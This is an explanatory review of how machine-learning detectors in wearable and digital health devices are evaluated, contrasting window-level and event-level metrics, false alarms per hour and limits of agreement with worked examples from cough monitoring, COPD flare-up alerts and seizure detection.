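# Matching machine-learning metrics to clinical endpoints in digital health: evaluation and reporting standards

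## From sensor readings to a clinical endpoint

Digital health technologies are devices and software that measure people's health outside the ordinary clinical examination, often for days or weeks. They include smartwatches, chest patches, microphones, and electrode headsets that record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Most produce a continuous signal, which a machine-learning algorithm turns into something a clinician can use, such as an alarm or a duration in minutes. Usually, software cuts the recording into short stretches called windows, each lasting from under a second to a few minutes, and the algorithm labels each one.

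To test an algorithm, researchers compare its output with a reference standard, the measurement or expert annotation they take as true. The simplest comparison counts how many windows of sensor data were labeled correctly. Treatment decisions and trial results, however, depend on the clinical endpoint, which describes a patient, such as the number of coughs in a day or the minutes awake in a night. High scores on windows do not guarantee a good estimate of the endpoint, because errors can multiply or cancel in the processing steps that turn labels into an endpoint.

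### The chain from signal to decision

One example is the fall detector that Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) describe step by step in *costream*. A sensor on the lower back measures acceleration along three axes, 100 times a second. Software combines the three readings into one magnitude, so the sensor's orientation does not matter. It then divides the stream into windows of 3 to 60 seconds, starting a new one every second, so neighbouring windows overlap. A classifier gives each window a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a fall.

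The software gives each instant the highest score of any window that contains it. When that score rises above a chosen threshold, the software opens an alarm episode. It merges episodes less than 60 seconds apart, on the assumption that a monitoring service would handle several alerts within a minute as one incident. The output is a list of alarms with their times. In practice, someone then combines the alarms into a summary for each patient, such as falls per month, and someone acts on it by sending help or referring the patient to a falls clinic.

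Researchers can check the output against the reference standard at any link in this chain. Checking the window labels gives window-level metrics, which many papers call "sample-level". Checking the list of alarms gives event-based metrics, along with false alarms per hour and the delay before each alarm. For each person, researchers can compare the device's total with the true total, or its diagnosis with the correct one. They can also check the scores for calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and the final decision for net benefit (whether the benefit of the hits outweighs the harm of the false alarms).

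### Counting right and wrong windows

Suppose a detector monitors one person for 24 hours in 8,640 non-overlapping 10-second windows. The person has an intermittent condition for 15 minutes of that day, or 90 windows.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 72 true positives (TP) | 108 false positives (FP) | 180 |
| Detector stays silent | 18 false negatives (FN) | 8,442 true negatives (TN) | 8,460 |
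| Total | 90 | 8,550 | 8,640 |

The common metrics are all ratios of these four counts. The last column below gives their values for a second detector that never fires.

| Metric | Formula | This detector | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80.0% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 98.7% | 100% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 40.0% | undefined |
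| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all windows | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) | 0.53 | 0 (by convention) |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with classifying patients, where the rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by declaring everyone low-risk. The imbalance here, 95 windows without the condition for each one with it, is plausible. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) cites a ratio of about 50 to 1 in a large collection of EEG recordings from newborns, where a detector that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

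Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the detector is right when the condition is present and when it is absent. Precision measures how often it is right when it raises an alarm, which is the situation a nurse or patient faces. In the example, only 40% of the positive windows are real. Precision also depends heavily on how common the condition is in the test data. If half of the test windows contained the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 98%. A researcher who tests on equal numbers of positive and negative windows can therefore report a precision far higher than wearers will experience. Specificity does not depend on how common the condition is, but even a high specificity can allow many false alarms. In the example, a specificity of 98.7% still produces 108 false positive windows a day.

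The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is calculated from the detector's scores before a threshold is applied. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the share of negative windows that the detector flags, which is 1 − specificity. The curve plots sensitivity against this share for every possible threshold, and the table above gives a single point on it. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive window has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / (positives × negatives), and here the denominator is 90 × 8,550 = 769,500 pairs. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A silent detector that assigns every window the same score also gets 0.5, so its AUROC is no better than guessing even though its accuracy is high.

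### Scoring events

An event is one clinical occurrence with a start and an end, such as a cough, a seizure or a fall. Window counts do not show how many events a detector found. Suppose the 90 positive windows came from four episodes, one of 12 minutes (72 windows) and three of one minute (6 windows each). A detector that caught all of the long episode and none of the short ones would produce exactly the counts in the table, and so would a detector that caught all the short episodes and three quarters of the long one. Both have a sensitivity of 80% by window, but by event the first has 25% and the second has 100%. Ziyabari, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events*, raise this concern about seizures, whose lengths vary enormously. With two seizures of 10 seconds and one of 1,000 seconds, the longest almost entirely determines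 the score.

Event-based scoring matches the detector's events to the reference events by overlap in time. A reference event with a match is a true positive, and one without a match is a false negative. A detected event without a match is a false positive. The formulas for sensitivity, precision and F1 are the same as in window-based scoring, but they use counts of events instead of windows.

Conventions differ on how much a detection must overlap an event to count. If a detection covers 5 seconds of a 10-second seizure, scoring in one-second windows gives five hits and five misses. The "any-overlap" rule gives one full hit, and would do so even if the detector had caught only one second. *DANCE* (2026), a study of event detection in EEG, uses a stricter test called intersection over union, which is the time both intervals share divided by the time at least one of them covers. Here the ratio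 is 5/10, or 0.5, and the detection counts only if the ratio reaches a set minimum. Ziyabari and colleagues propose partial credit in proportion to the overlap. Kljajic and colleagues point out a loophole in the any-overlap rule. A detector that fires continuously overlaps every seizure, so it has perfect event sensitivity and may register just one very long false detection.

Events also lack a natural count of true negatives. Seizures can be counted, but an eight-hour night without one could be a single non-event, eight hourly non-events or 28,800 one-second ones, and nothing in the patient's physiology determines which count to use. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a scoring framework for seizure detectors, omits specificity and accuracy partly for this reason. The ordinary AUROC has the same problem because it depends on specificity.

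The false-alarm rate fills the gap, because its denominator is time:

false-alarm rate = false detections / hours (or days) of monitoring

The window table cannot show the number of false alarms per unit of time, because its 108 false windows, which add up to 18 minutes, might be one long false alarm or 108 separate ones. Readers also have to check how a paper defines "false alarm rate". *Early Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit* defines it as the share of alarms that are false, or 1 − precision, which would be 60% for the windows in the example. Clinicians seem to care most about the rate per unit of time. Ziyabari and colleagues report that critical-care staff were emphatic that few false alarms per 24 hours was the most important condition for accepting a detection system.

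Aderinola and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring unit affects model comparisons. They trained five classifiers on 124 real falls from 32 people and scored the same fitted models by window and by event. The models differed in how their false positives clustered. QUANT, which summarises intervals of the signal, produced 1.09 false windows for each false alarm. ResNet, a deep neural network, produced about 6, though the uncertainty is wide (2.5 to 9.9) because there were so few people. Scoring by window counted each of those windows as an error, whereas a monitoring service would have received one call. QUANT scored best overall under both methods, but in 6 of 20 combinations of window length and data split, different models scored best under the two methods.

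The event scores also showed that detecting more falls meant more false alarms. At the standard threshold, QUANT found 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour. At a much lower threshold, it found 94% with 3.41 an hour. If those rates held around the clock, the wearer would go from about 8 false alarms a day to about 82.

### Bias and limits of agreement

Many endpoints are quantities, measured in units such as minutes or breaths per minute, so scoring them only as right or wrong is too coarse. The detector in the example flagged 180 windows, or 30 minutes, of a condition that lasted 15 minutes. A clinician needs to know how large such errors are and whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

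The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman gave the standard answer in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986). For each person, subtract the reference value from the device's value. The mean of these differences, m, is the bias. With SD as their standard deviation, the limits of agreement are

m ± 2 × SD

The limits of agreement lie about two standard deviations (more exactly, 1.96) either side of the bias, which is the mean difference. If the differences follow a roughly normal distribution, about 95% of future differences should fall between these limits. For example, if five people (far too few for a real study) have differences of +15, +5, 0, −5 and +10 minutes, the bias is +5 minutes and the standard deviation is 7.9 minutes. Using two standard deviations, the limits are about −11 and +21 minutes.

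Bland and Altman argued against the common practice of reporting a correlation coefficient instead of limits of agreement. A watch that always showed twice the true sleeping time would correlate perfectly with the reference standard but be wrong every night. Whether limits of −11 to +21 minutes are good enough is a clinical judgement. *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement*, which compares devices for measuring breathing rate in people with chronic lung disease, advises researchers to set the acceptable range in advance. It also notes that the limits are estimates and are often reported with confidence intervals.

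### Four kinds of endpoint

Which of these measures fits depends on what the clinician wants to know. Most endpoints for wearables are one of four kinds.

A count is the number of events in a period, such as coughs per day. The natural check is the bias and limits of agreement between the device's count and the true count. Event sensitivity and precision need to be reported as well, because errors can cancel out. For example, a device that misses 20 coughs and records 20 false ones still reports the correct total.

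A duration endpoint is the total length of the episodes, sometimes expressed as a share of recording time. Examples are minutes awake at night and seizure burden, the minutes of seizure per hour of recording. Window-level counts match this type of endpoint most closely. If the windows do not overlap, the error in the total is (FP − FN) × window length, which in the example is (108 − 18) × 10 seconds, or 15 minutes too many. A reader who saw only the sensitivity would expect the detector to underestimate the total.

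When the endpoint is an alert that must come in time, event sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the delay all matter, and the definition of the delay needs checking. *Toward Real-Time Detection of Intravenous Infiltration Using a Low-Cost Strain-Sensing Patch* concerns a sensor that warns when a drip leaks into the surrounding tissue. It sensibly scores alert episodes rather than single readings. Its algorithm confirms an alert only at the fifth suspicious reading in a row, but the study calculates the delay up to the first of the five, so a nurse would hear the alarm four readings later than the published delay implies.

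The last kind is a diagnosis for each person. Healthy people can be counted, so true negatives are defined again, and specificity and AUROC can be calculated. But the unit is now the person, so some rule has to combine the predictions from thousands of windows into one diagnosis. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables*, warn that a model with over 90% accuracy can still produce many false predictions. Windows of 30 seconds produce 120 predictions an hour, so an error rate of 10% means 12 mistakes an hour and nearly 300 a day. A rule that diagnosed anyone with a single positive window would label almost every healthy wearer as ill, even with high specificity per window.

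### What window-level metrics are good for

Window-level metrics are still useful. Training usually adjusts a model window by window, so developers need a score at that level. Window scores also help with debugging because they show when a model goes wrong, such as whenever the wearer walks or in the first seconds of each episode. Dan and colleagues recommend reporting window and event scores together.

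Window-level metrics are also finer-grained. On a day with four events, event sensitivity can take only five values, while window sensitivity with 90 positive windows can take 91, so it can reflect smaller improvements. However, windows from one person resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent windows would. Window-level metrics also depend less on matching rules. When Aderinola and colleagues counted detections that began somewhat earlier before a fall, event-level F1 changed in 12 of 100 results, by as much as 0.065, which is about the gap between neighbouring models in their ranking.

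These metrics become a problem when they are reported in place of the endpoint, and they are very common. According to *DANCE*, the most frequent measure in EEG event detection is an F1 score computed on individual time points. *How to Count Coughs* (2024) finds specificity and accuracy in over 60% of cough-detection studies. A broader review, *Wearable Technologies for Health Promotion and Disease Prevention in Older Adults* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 109 studies, of which 43 used performance metrics: sensitivity appeared in 29, accuracy in 23, specificity in 22, precision and recall in 11, and F1 in 11. Measures of error on a scale were rare, with root-mean-square error in three studies and mean absolute error in one. The review counts metrics by name only, so "sensitivity" may refer to windows, falls or people. Eighteen of the 109 studies concerned falls, where one would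 expect false alarms per day, and eight concerned sleep, where one would expect errors in minutes. Yet the common metrics listed in the review include neither false alarms per day nor limits of agreement.

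## Counting coughs

Doctors have traditionally judged how bad a cough is by asking the patient. Patients' answers correlate only moderately with how often they cough, so researchers have spent decades building monitors that count coughs. According to *Measuring cough* (2023), objective cough frequency has become the primary outcome in clinical trials of cough medicines. In the reference standard, a person listens to a recording and counts the coughs, which is slow and expensive.

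### What to count

*How to Count Coughs*, by Lara Orlandic and colleagues, takes four endpoints from the European Respiratory Society's 2007 guidelines: counts of cough events, seconds containing at least one cough, breaths followed by a cough, and cough bouts (runs of coughs close together). The guidelines rank none of these above the others, but the totals can differ a lot. Three coughs on one breath, spread over two seconds, count as three events, two cough-seconds, one cough breath and one bout.

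Trials typically report the number of explosive cough sounds per hour. Holt, Dockry and colleagues (2024), in *An exploration of clinically meaningful definitions of cough bouts*, object that this ignores how coughs cluster into bouts, which contribute to how severe a cough feels and to its physical complications. They also note that bouts have no standard definition, so two monitors could count different numbers of bouts from identical coughs.

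The choice of unit also affects a monitor's measured accuracy. In *Dynamics of Cough Frequency in Adults Undergoing Treatment for Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, half of the cough episodes contained a single cough, 24% contained two and 26% contained three or more, with a maximum of 21. At those rates, 100 episodes contain at least 176 coughs, so a monitor that registered one cough per episode would detect every episode but miss at least 43% of the coughs.

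The 2007 guidelines recommended monitors that could run for 24 hours. EMJ's *Counting Coughs ERS 2025 Highlights on Objective Cough Monitoring* (2025), a report on the Society's congress by employees of a monitor maker, recommends recording for seven days by default in most studies. Seven days gave an accurate estimate for most participants with a problematic cough, though those with highly variable coughing needed closer to eight. The report does not have the standing of a Society guideline, but the statistical reason for its recommendation is sound. *Converting a Cough Counter into a Cough Monitor* (den Brinker, Crooks and Morice, 2026) puts the day-to-day standard deviation at 30–40% of a frequent cougher's mean count. If days were independent, averaging seven of them would reduce this to 11–15%. But averaging does not reduce a constant error, so a monitor that adds 20 false coughs every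 day also adds 20 to the seven-day average.

### One classifier, four test sets

Orlandic and colleagues studied how much a cough detector's scores depend on the test method. They used the only open dataset they knew of that marks the start and end of each cough. Its recordings capture healthy volunteers coughing on request, breathing, clearing their throats, talking and laughing, sometimes with traffic noise or while moving. The team trained a classifier on sound from a chest microphone, added coughs from a crowdsourced collection, and cut the test recordings into 0.8-second windows.

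They then built four test sets with the same number of cough recordings but different amounts of other sounds. The first balanced coughs against breathing and background noise, and the second against sounds that are easy to mistake for coughs. The third imitated the mix in a published study, and the fourth used all the available recordings.

Sensitivity was identical on all four test sets because they contained the same coughs. Precision fell by 15.1% between the first set and the fourth, and false positives per hour rose 2.5-fold. Accuracy and negative predictive value (the share of "no cough" labels that are right), however, were highest on the fourth set, which had the most challenging noises, because coughs made up the smallest share of it. Specificity and AUROC stayed high on all four sets because true negatives vastly outnumbered false positives. A developer could therefore raise a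 detector's reported accuracy just by adding silence to the test set.

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, ran a cough classifier on 2,000 environmental sound clips, of which 40 were coughs. The classifier found 32 of the coughs and raised 48 false detections, so its accuracy was 97.2% but its precision was 40%.

Precision reported alone can also mislead. Using event-based scoring, Orlandic and colleagues found that precision was 1.2% higher on the second test set than on the third, yet the second set had 28.9% more false positives per hour. The third set contained many silent recordings, which added monitoring time but few errors. They recommend reporting sensitivity, precision, F1 (which some statisticians dispute) and false positives per hour, along with the ratio of coughs to other sounds and a description of those sounds.

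In the paper's breakdown of the literature, 85% of studies reported sensitivity and 62% reported specificity. Accuracy, precision, F1 and false positives per hour were each reported by fewer than half, although the paper's conclusion puts accuracy above 60%, alongside specificity.

### Window length and event rules

A cough typically lasts 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but some detectors give each five-second window a single label. These detectors can count at most two coughs in ten seconds, even if the patient coughs ten times. The undercount is largest in the worst attacks, and it can hide the benefit of a treatment. If a drug reduced those ten coughs to five, spread over the same ten seconds, the detector would still count two.

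Very short windows have a different problem, which is that they can split a cough in two. Orlandic and colleagues treat a window as positive if it contains any part of a cough, so a cough that crosses a boundary produces two positive windows. They retrained their classifier at window lengths from 0.4 to 1 second, in steps of 0.1. The number of true positives fell steadily as the windows grew, with a standard deviation across the lengths of 95 coughs, compared with 23 under event-based scoring. They attribute the fall to longer windows merging neighbouring coughs. Split coughs at the short lengths would produce the same pattern, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two effects.

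For event-based scoring, the team adapted timescoring, software built on the SzCORE rules for seizures, to the physiology of a cough. Pressure builds in the lungs for about 0.2 seconds, and the explosive burst lasts 0.03 to 0.05 seconds. A predicted cough therefore still matches an annotated one if their start or end times differ by up to 0.25 seconds. The software splits any event longer than 0.6 seconds, because a single cough rarely lasts longer than that. If a detector mistook 1.8 seconds of laughter for coughing, the error would count as three false positives.

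Sensitivity was 57.4% by window and 73.1% by event, but the event-based version differed in its software as well as its scoring. It overlapped its windows by half, searched each positive window for peaks in sound power, merged peaks that were too close together and adjusted the start and end of each cough to give it a plausible length. Orlandic and colleagues suggest that the overlap helped to catch coughs that would otherwise have been missed. Because the detector and the scoring changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the 15.7-point difference came from each. Separating their effects would require scoring one fixed set of outputs both ways, as Aderinola and colleagues did with falls.

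The results also come from healthy people coughing on purpose. The authors acknowledge this and call for an open, labelled dataset from patients. Accuracy would rise with added silence whoever was coughing, because that follows from the formulas. But the 73.1% depends on the people recorded, so it should not be expected to hold for someone with chronic lung disease.

Event-based scores can look poor beside those in the older literature. *Cough-E* (Albini, Orlandic and colleagues, 2024) describes a low-power detector that the same laboratory built later, and reports an event-based sensitivity of 71% and precision of 78%. Its table of earlier systems lists sensitivities of 83 to 95% and marks them as window-based. A reader who missed that label would conclude that the new detector is worse, but these numbers are not enough to tell.

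### From detections to a daily total

None of the four measures that Orlandic and colleagues recommend is the error in the endpoint itself, which is the difference between the monitor's total cough count and the true count. In its 2007 guidelines, the Society did ask for agreement between manual and automated counts. Vitalograph's web page *Measuring cough from proven foundations to intelligent automation* states that sensitivity and precision matter, but that the accuracy of the cough count decides whether an automated endpoint is useful. Vitalograph sells cough monitoring and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the arithmetic supports it.

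Solkhan and colleagues provide the numbers for an example. On a test set of 12,161 recordings, 2,704 of them coughs, their calibrated classifier flagged 3,168, which is 17% too many. They then filtered out detections that did not resemble known coughs. At one setting the filter kept 90% of the true detections and removed about two-thirds of the false ones, raising precision from 60% to roughly 80%. The number flagged would then be about 2,130, or 21% too few. Precision improved by 20 points and the total became slightly less accurate. (The authors picked this setting using the test labels and say that it is not ready for use. An earlier threshold, tuned on one half of the data, scored an F1 of 82% there and 34% on the other half.)

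Errors can also cancel out. *Unraveling the neuro-immune axis in cough hypersensitivity* (2026) cites a "Neural Cough Counter" with an event error rate of about 0.31, where 0 is perfect, but an average hourly count error of only 8.48%, probably because missed coughs and false detections offset each other within the hour. That is acceptable for an hourly total, provided the errors also balance in other patients and rooms.

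### Pooled results from 16 studies

In the largest summary of monitor accuracy, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Cough Frequency Monitors*, Rodrigues, Passafaro and colleagues (2026) pooled 16 studies with 52,612 events and found a sensitivity of 89% (95% confidence interval 84 to 93%) and a specificity of 99% (98 to 100%). Assuming that coughs made up 7.43% of cases, they calculated a precision of 87.7%. They say they derived this from the pooled likelihood ratios, but their positive likelihood ratio of 41 would give about 77%. The 87.7% figure follows from the rounded sensitivity and specificity.

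The assumed prevalence matters more than that discrepancy. If each case were a second of recording, 7.43% would mean about 6,400 coughs a day. The figure is plausible, however, as a share of sounds. Many monitors first pick out sudden noises and classify only those, and in den Brinker and colleagues' annotated data from bedrooms, a median of 11% of the sounds were coughs, with a lower share expected in normal use. At a specificity of 99%, a device that judges every second would therefore produce far more false positives than one that judges a few thousand sounds a day. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the original studies did not clearly define how they calculated accuracy.

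Their subgroup results fit this explanation. Specificity was 95% in studies of voluntary coughs and close to 100% in studies of spontaneous ones, and it was higher at home than in clinics. Homes are probably not acoustically easier than clinics, but long recordings of daily life contain far more silence than short test sessions, which adds easy true negatives. The subgroups are small, though, and other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

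The review also has gaps in its evidence on sensitivity. It pooled only studies that reported both sensitivity and specificity, which excluded three that reported only sensitivity. One of these, by Turner and Bothamley (2014), tested the PulmoTrack-CC monitor on ten people with chronic cough. The PulmoTrack-CC study that was included is *Validation of an ambulatory cough detection and counting application using voluntary cough* (Vizel, Yigla and colleagues, 2010), by a team that included the manufacturer. Its participants were healthy volunteers who coughed on purpose while being recorded for 25 minutes each, and the review reports its accuracy as 100%.

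Human annotation can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. *Nighttime Continuous Contactless Smartphone-Based Cough Monitoring for the Ward* (Barata, Cleres and colleagues, 2023) excluded sounds from its analysis when annotators were unsure whether they were coughs, which removes the cases a monitor is most likely to get wrong. Rodrigues and colleagues rated the risk of bias from the reference standard as unclear in 17 of the 19 studies they reviewed.

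### A day of one-second windows

The following calculation applies the pooled sensitivity (89%) and specificity (99%) to a full day, or 86,400 seconds. Suppose that a patient coughs 500 times, that each cough falls in its own one-second window, and that the monitor counts one cough for every positive window. Suppose also that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every window, whatever the time of day or the noise in the room.

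The monitor detects 445 of the 500 coughs (89%) and wrongly flags 859 of the 85,900 windows without a cough (1%), so it displays 1,304 coughs instead of 500. Precision is 445 / 1,304 = 34%, which means about two in three detections are false. Accuracy is (445 + 85,041) / 86,400 = 98.9%, slightly below the 99.4% that a monitor would score if it never detected anything.

The table repeats this for two higher specificities. The last column shows the improvement the monitor would report if a drug halved the patient's coughs to 250 a day.

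| Specificity per window | False detections | Coughs shown (true number 500) | Precision | Accuracy | False detections per hour | Fall shown when coughs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 859 | 1,304 | 34.1% | 98.9% | 36 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 86 | 531 | 83.8% | 99.8% | 3.6 | 42% |
| 99.97% | 26 | 471 | 94.5% | 99.9% | 1.1 | 47% |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to accuracy but almost 50 to precision. It also determines whether the drug effect measured in a trial would be close to its true size. The confidence interval of the pooled specificity, 98 to 100%, is therefore too wide to be useful here. The patient would have 1,718 false detections and a precision of 21% at 98% specificity, but no false detections at 100%.

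The first row is not a forecast for commercial monitors. If a device judged only sounds, and 7.43% of them were coughs, it would judge about 6,230 other sounds along with 500 coughs. At 99% specificity, it would make 62 false detections instead of 859. The assumption that each cough has its own window is also generous, because coughs cluster. Real false detections are also concentrated in noisy hours.

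Measured results suggest that good monitors have a per-second specificity well above 99%. Hyfe's *ATS 2024*, the manufacturer's summary of its own validation, covers 477 hours of recording from 20 people. The monitor detected 3,715 of 4,102 cough-seconds and had 520 false positives, or 1.09 an hour. Coughs occupied only 0.24% of the recording, yet precision was 87.7%, by coincidence the same as in the meta-analysis. If each false positive occupied one second, specificity was about 99.97%, as in the last row of the table. A device with thirty times as many false positives would still have a specificity above 99%.

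*Validation of the Hyfe cough monitoring system* (Chaccour, Sánchez-Olivieri and colleagues, 2024), a preprint about the same monitor, reports 1.03 false positives an hour (0.84 to 1.24) and compares the monitor's hourly counts with manual ones. The correlation was 0.99, but correlation alone is weak evidence of agreement. The fitted line is more informative, with a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of 0.68. If the line predicts the monitor's count from the manual one, the predicted count is about 95 for an hour with 100 coughs and 0.68 for an hour with none. The undercount is trivial, but the overcount could matter for someone who rarely coughs.

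### Alerts for flare-ups of lung disease

People with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition, have flare-ups that can put them in hospital. Early treatment speeds recovery, and coughing often increases before a flare-up, so a monitor could give a warning. The endpoint here is the alert rather than the daily cough count, which is only an input to it.

*Improved Precision of COPD Exacerbation Detection in Night-Time Cough Monitoring* (Den Brinker, Thackray-Nocera and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,694 days of data from 32 patients. A device in the bedroom counted coughs between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The original alert rule fired if a smoothed count was far above the patient's own recent baseline on two of three days. The study added a second rule that fired after three or four consecutive rises with a large enough total increase.

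They treated a run of alert days as one alert, and a flare-up as one event that began when the patient started steroids or antibiotics. An alert was correct if it started during a flare-up or in the 14 days before. As with seizures, true negatives have no natural count, so they regard specificity, accuracy and the ROC curve as undefined. Scoring each day separately would define them, but someone would have to decide whether each day of gradual worsening or recovery belonged to the flare-up. It would not help much anyway, because ten false alerts in 1,800 days would still give a daily specificity above 99%.

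Instead, the team reported sensitivity, precision, false alerts per unit of time and lead time. With both rules, the system caught 18 of 27 flare-ups in the full group. Some patients do not cough more when they get worse, so the team also used age and a symptom score to select 22 patients likely to benefit. In that group, the system caught 18 of 21 flare-ups (86%), with 5 to 10 false alerts in 1,817 days, or one to two per patient per year. Precision was 65 to 78%. These figures are ranges because some alerts may have been real flare-ups that nobody reported.

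These are the right quantities for the decision, but the 86% should be reported with the lead times. Eight of the 18 alerts came after the flare-up had started. Of the other ten, eight came at least six days ahead, one came a day ahead and one came on the day itself. A patient in the selected group thus had about a 38% chance (8 of 21) of getting at least six days' warning. Some alerts could also have fallen within the 14-day allowance by chance, since 21 such periods cover about 16% of the monitored days. The authors designed and tested the second rule on the same data, and say the system needs validation in new patients.

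Some developers would also set an error limit for the underlying cough counter, such as one false positive per hour. In their 2026 paper, den Brinker and colleagues object that no fixed limit suits every use. One of their patients fell to between 0 and 20 coughs a night. At about one false positive an hour, the counter would add around ten over a 12-hour night, so false positives could make up much of that patient's count. Ten false positives would hardly matter for a patient with 200 coughs a night.

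The alert system's own scale shows the difference. It converts the night's count C into

B = 3.45 × log₁₀(1 + 0.04 × C)

so that ordinary night-to-night variation has about the same size in light and heavy coughers. On a typical patient's scale, the upper quartile lies about 0.35 above the median. Ten false coughs added to a silent night raise B by 0.50, which is more than that normal variation. Added to 200 real coughs, they raise it by 0.07.

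The authors propose estimating each patient's false positives every night and comparing them with the cough count and its usual variation. The estimate is (1 − specificity) × the number of sounds the classifier judged, so at a specificity of 99.4%, 2,000 sounds would give about 12 false coughs. In one patient, the estimate rose suddenly around day 80 while the cough count fell, probably because people had started using the bedroom differently. The authors consider alerts from that period questionable. A fixed specificity from the laboratory would not have revealed the change. The estimate is still rough because it relies on the specificity measured when the team trained the patient's classifier, on a selection of sounds that favoured louder ones. To protect privacy, the device did not keep full recordings, so nobody could count the false coughs by listening.

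## Detecting epileptic seizures

In an epileptic seizure, abnormal electrical activity disrupts the brain. Some seizures cause convulsions, and others cause only a blank stare or a strange feeling. A detector can serve two endpoints. It can raise an alarm that brings help during a seizure, and it can count seizures so that a neurologist can judge whether treatment is working. Patients' own counts are unreliable. *Seizure Detection Devices* (Baumgartner, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) cites a hospital study in which patients failed to document 55.5% of their seizures and 85.8% of those that began during sleep.

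### How SzCORE scores a recording

Dan and colleagues designed SzCORE because earlier studies used such different datasets and metrics that nobody could compare their results. It covers EEG from the 19 standard scalp electrodes and scores each recording in two ways against annotations by human experts.

The first way is to have the software compare the expert's label with the detector's for each one-second window. A window counts as seizure if the seizure fills more than half of it. The detector may analyse much longer stretches of signal, as long as it outputs a label for every second. Dan and colleagues chose one second because that is the resolution they expect of a human annotator.

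The second way is by event. The software applies these rules:

1. Merge events less than 90 seconds apart.
2. Split any event longer than 5 minutes into pieces of at most 5 minutes.
3. Extend each annotated seizure by 30 seconds before its start and 60 seconds after its end.
4. Count a hit for each extended seizure that a detection overlaps, however briefly, and a miss for each of the others.
5. Count a false alarm for each detection that overlaps no extended seizure.

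The tolerances are there because it is hard to tell exactly when a seizure starts and ends. The EEG often changes gradually, movement can obscure it, and detectors often pick up subtle changes just outside the annotated period. A slightly early detection may also help the patient. The 90-second limit for merging is the sum of the two tolerances. The other limit is 5 minutes because seizures rarely last longer. Those that do are called status epilepticus, which is an emergency.

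Dan and colleagues want both window and event scores reported. Window scores are useful to developers, but a clinician cannot determine from them how many seizures the patient had, how many the detector missed or how many false alarms it raised. Both types of scoring include sensitivity, precision and F1, and event scoring also includes false alarms per day.

They exclude specificity and accuracy from both because events have no natural count of true negatives, and seconds without a seizure vastly outnumber seconds with one.

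### One recording, four detectors

Suppose a patient has three seizures in 24 hours, lasting 60, 60 and 300 seconds and separated by several hours. The seizures take up 420 of the day's 86,400 seconds. The table shows how four imaginary detectors score under the SzCORE rules, with accuracy added for comparison.

| Detector | Window sensitivity | Window precision | Window accuracy | Event sensitivity | Event precision | False alarms per day |
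|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: catches all of the longest seizure, misses the others | 71% | 100% | 99.9% | 33% | 100% | 0 |
| B: fires for 5 seconds during each seizure | 3.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| C: fires for 5 seconds, starting 30 seconds after each seizure ends | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| D: catches all three in full and adds ten false alarms of 10 seconds | 100% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% | 23% | 10 |

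Detector A scores reasonably well by window because the one seizure it detects accounts for 300 of the 420 seconds of seizure activity. A neurologist using it to count seizures would record one instead of three. Detector D also scores well by window because its false alarms total only 100 seconds, but a nurse would answer 13 alarms that day and find a seizure at three of them.

Event scoring has the opposite weakness. Detector B has a perfect event score and would be fine for counting seizures, but it would put the day's total seizure time at 15 seconds instead of 7 minutes. Detector C has the same perfect score, although every alarm comes after the seizure has ended. All four detectors have nearly the same accuracy.

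Real detectors show the same disagreement. In one example recording in *DANCE*, a competing model makes errors that lower its event F1 but not its window F1.

### How much depends on the rules

Dan and colleagues call their choice of parameters "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic". They write that the parameters would ideally suit a particular use or reflect the known uncertainty in the annotations. An alarm, for example, needs tighter timing than software that marks passages for later review. Dan and colleagues chose general-purpose values and expect some users to change them.

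Merging can reduce seizure counts. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) applied the merging and splitting rules to the 469 seizures that experts had marked in the evaluation part of the Temple University Hospital seizure collection (TUSZ), which left 340 events. A detector could therefore have a perfect event score and still report 129 fewer seizures than the experts did, which would matter if the count were the endpoint of a drug trial. In the Siena collection the count stayed at 47, so the effect depends on how closely a patient's seizures follow one another.

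Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2023), in *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection*, observe that false positives most often occur around seizures, so the tolerances matter. Under SzCORE, a 60-second seizure has an accepted zone of 150 seconds, so some detections that would be false positives under a stricter rule count as correct.

The overlap rule has the largest effect in the example. Under the partial credit that Ziyabari and colleagues propose, detector A would still score 33%, but detector B would fall from 100% to 6%. The minimum intersection over union that *DANCE* requires would probably give detector B no credit, because its detections cover at most a twelfth of any seizure.

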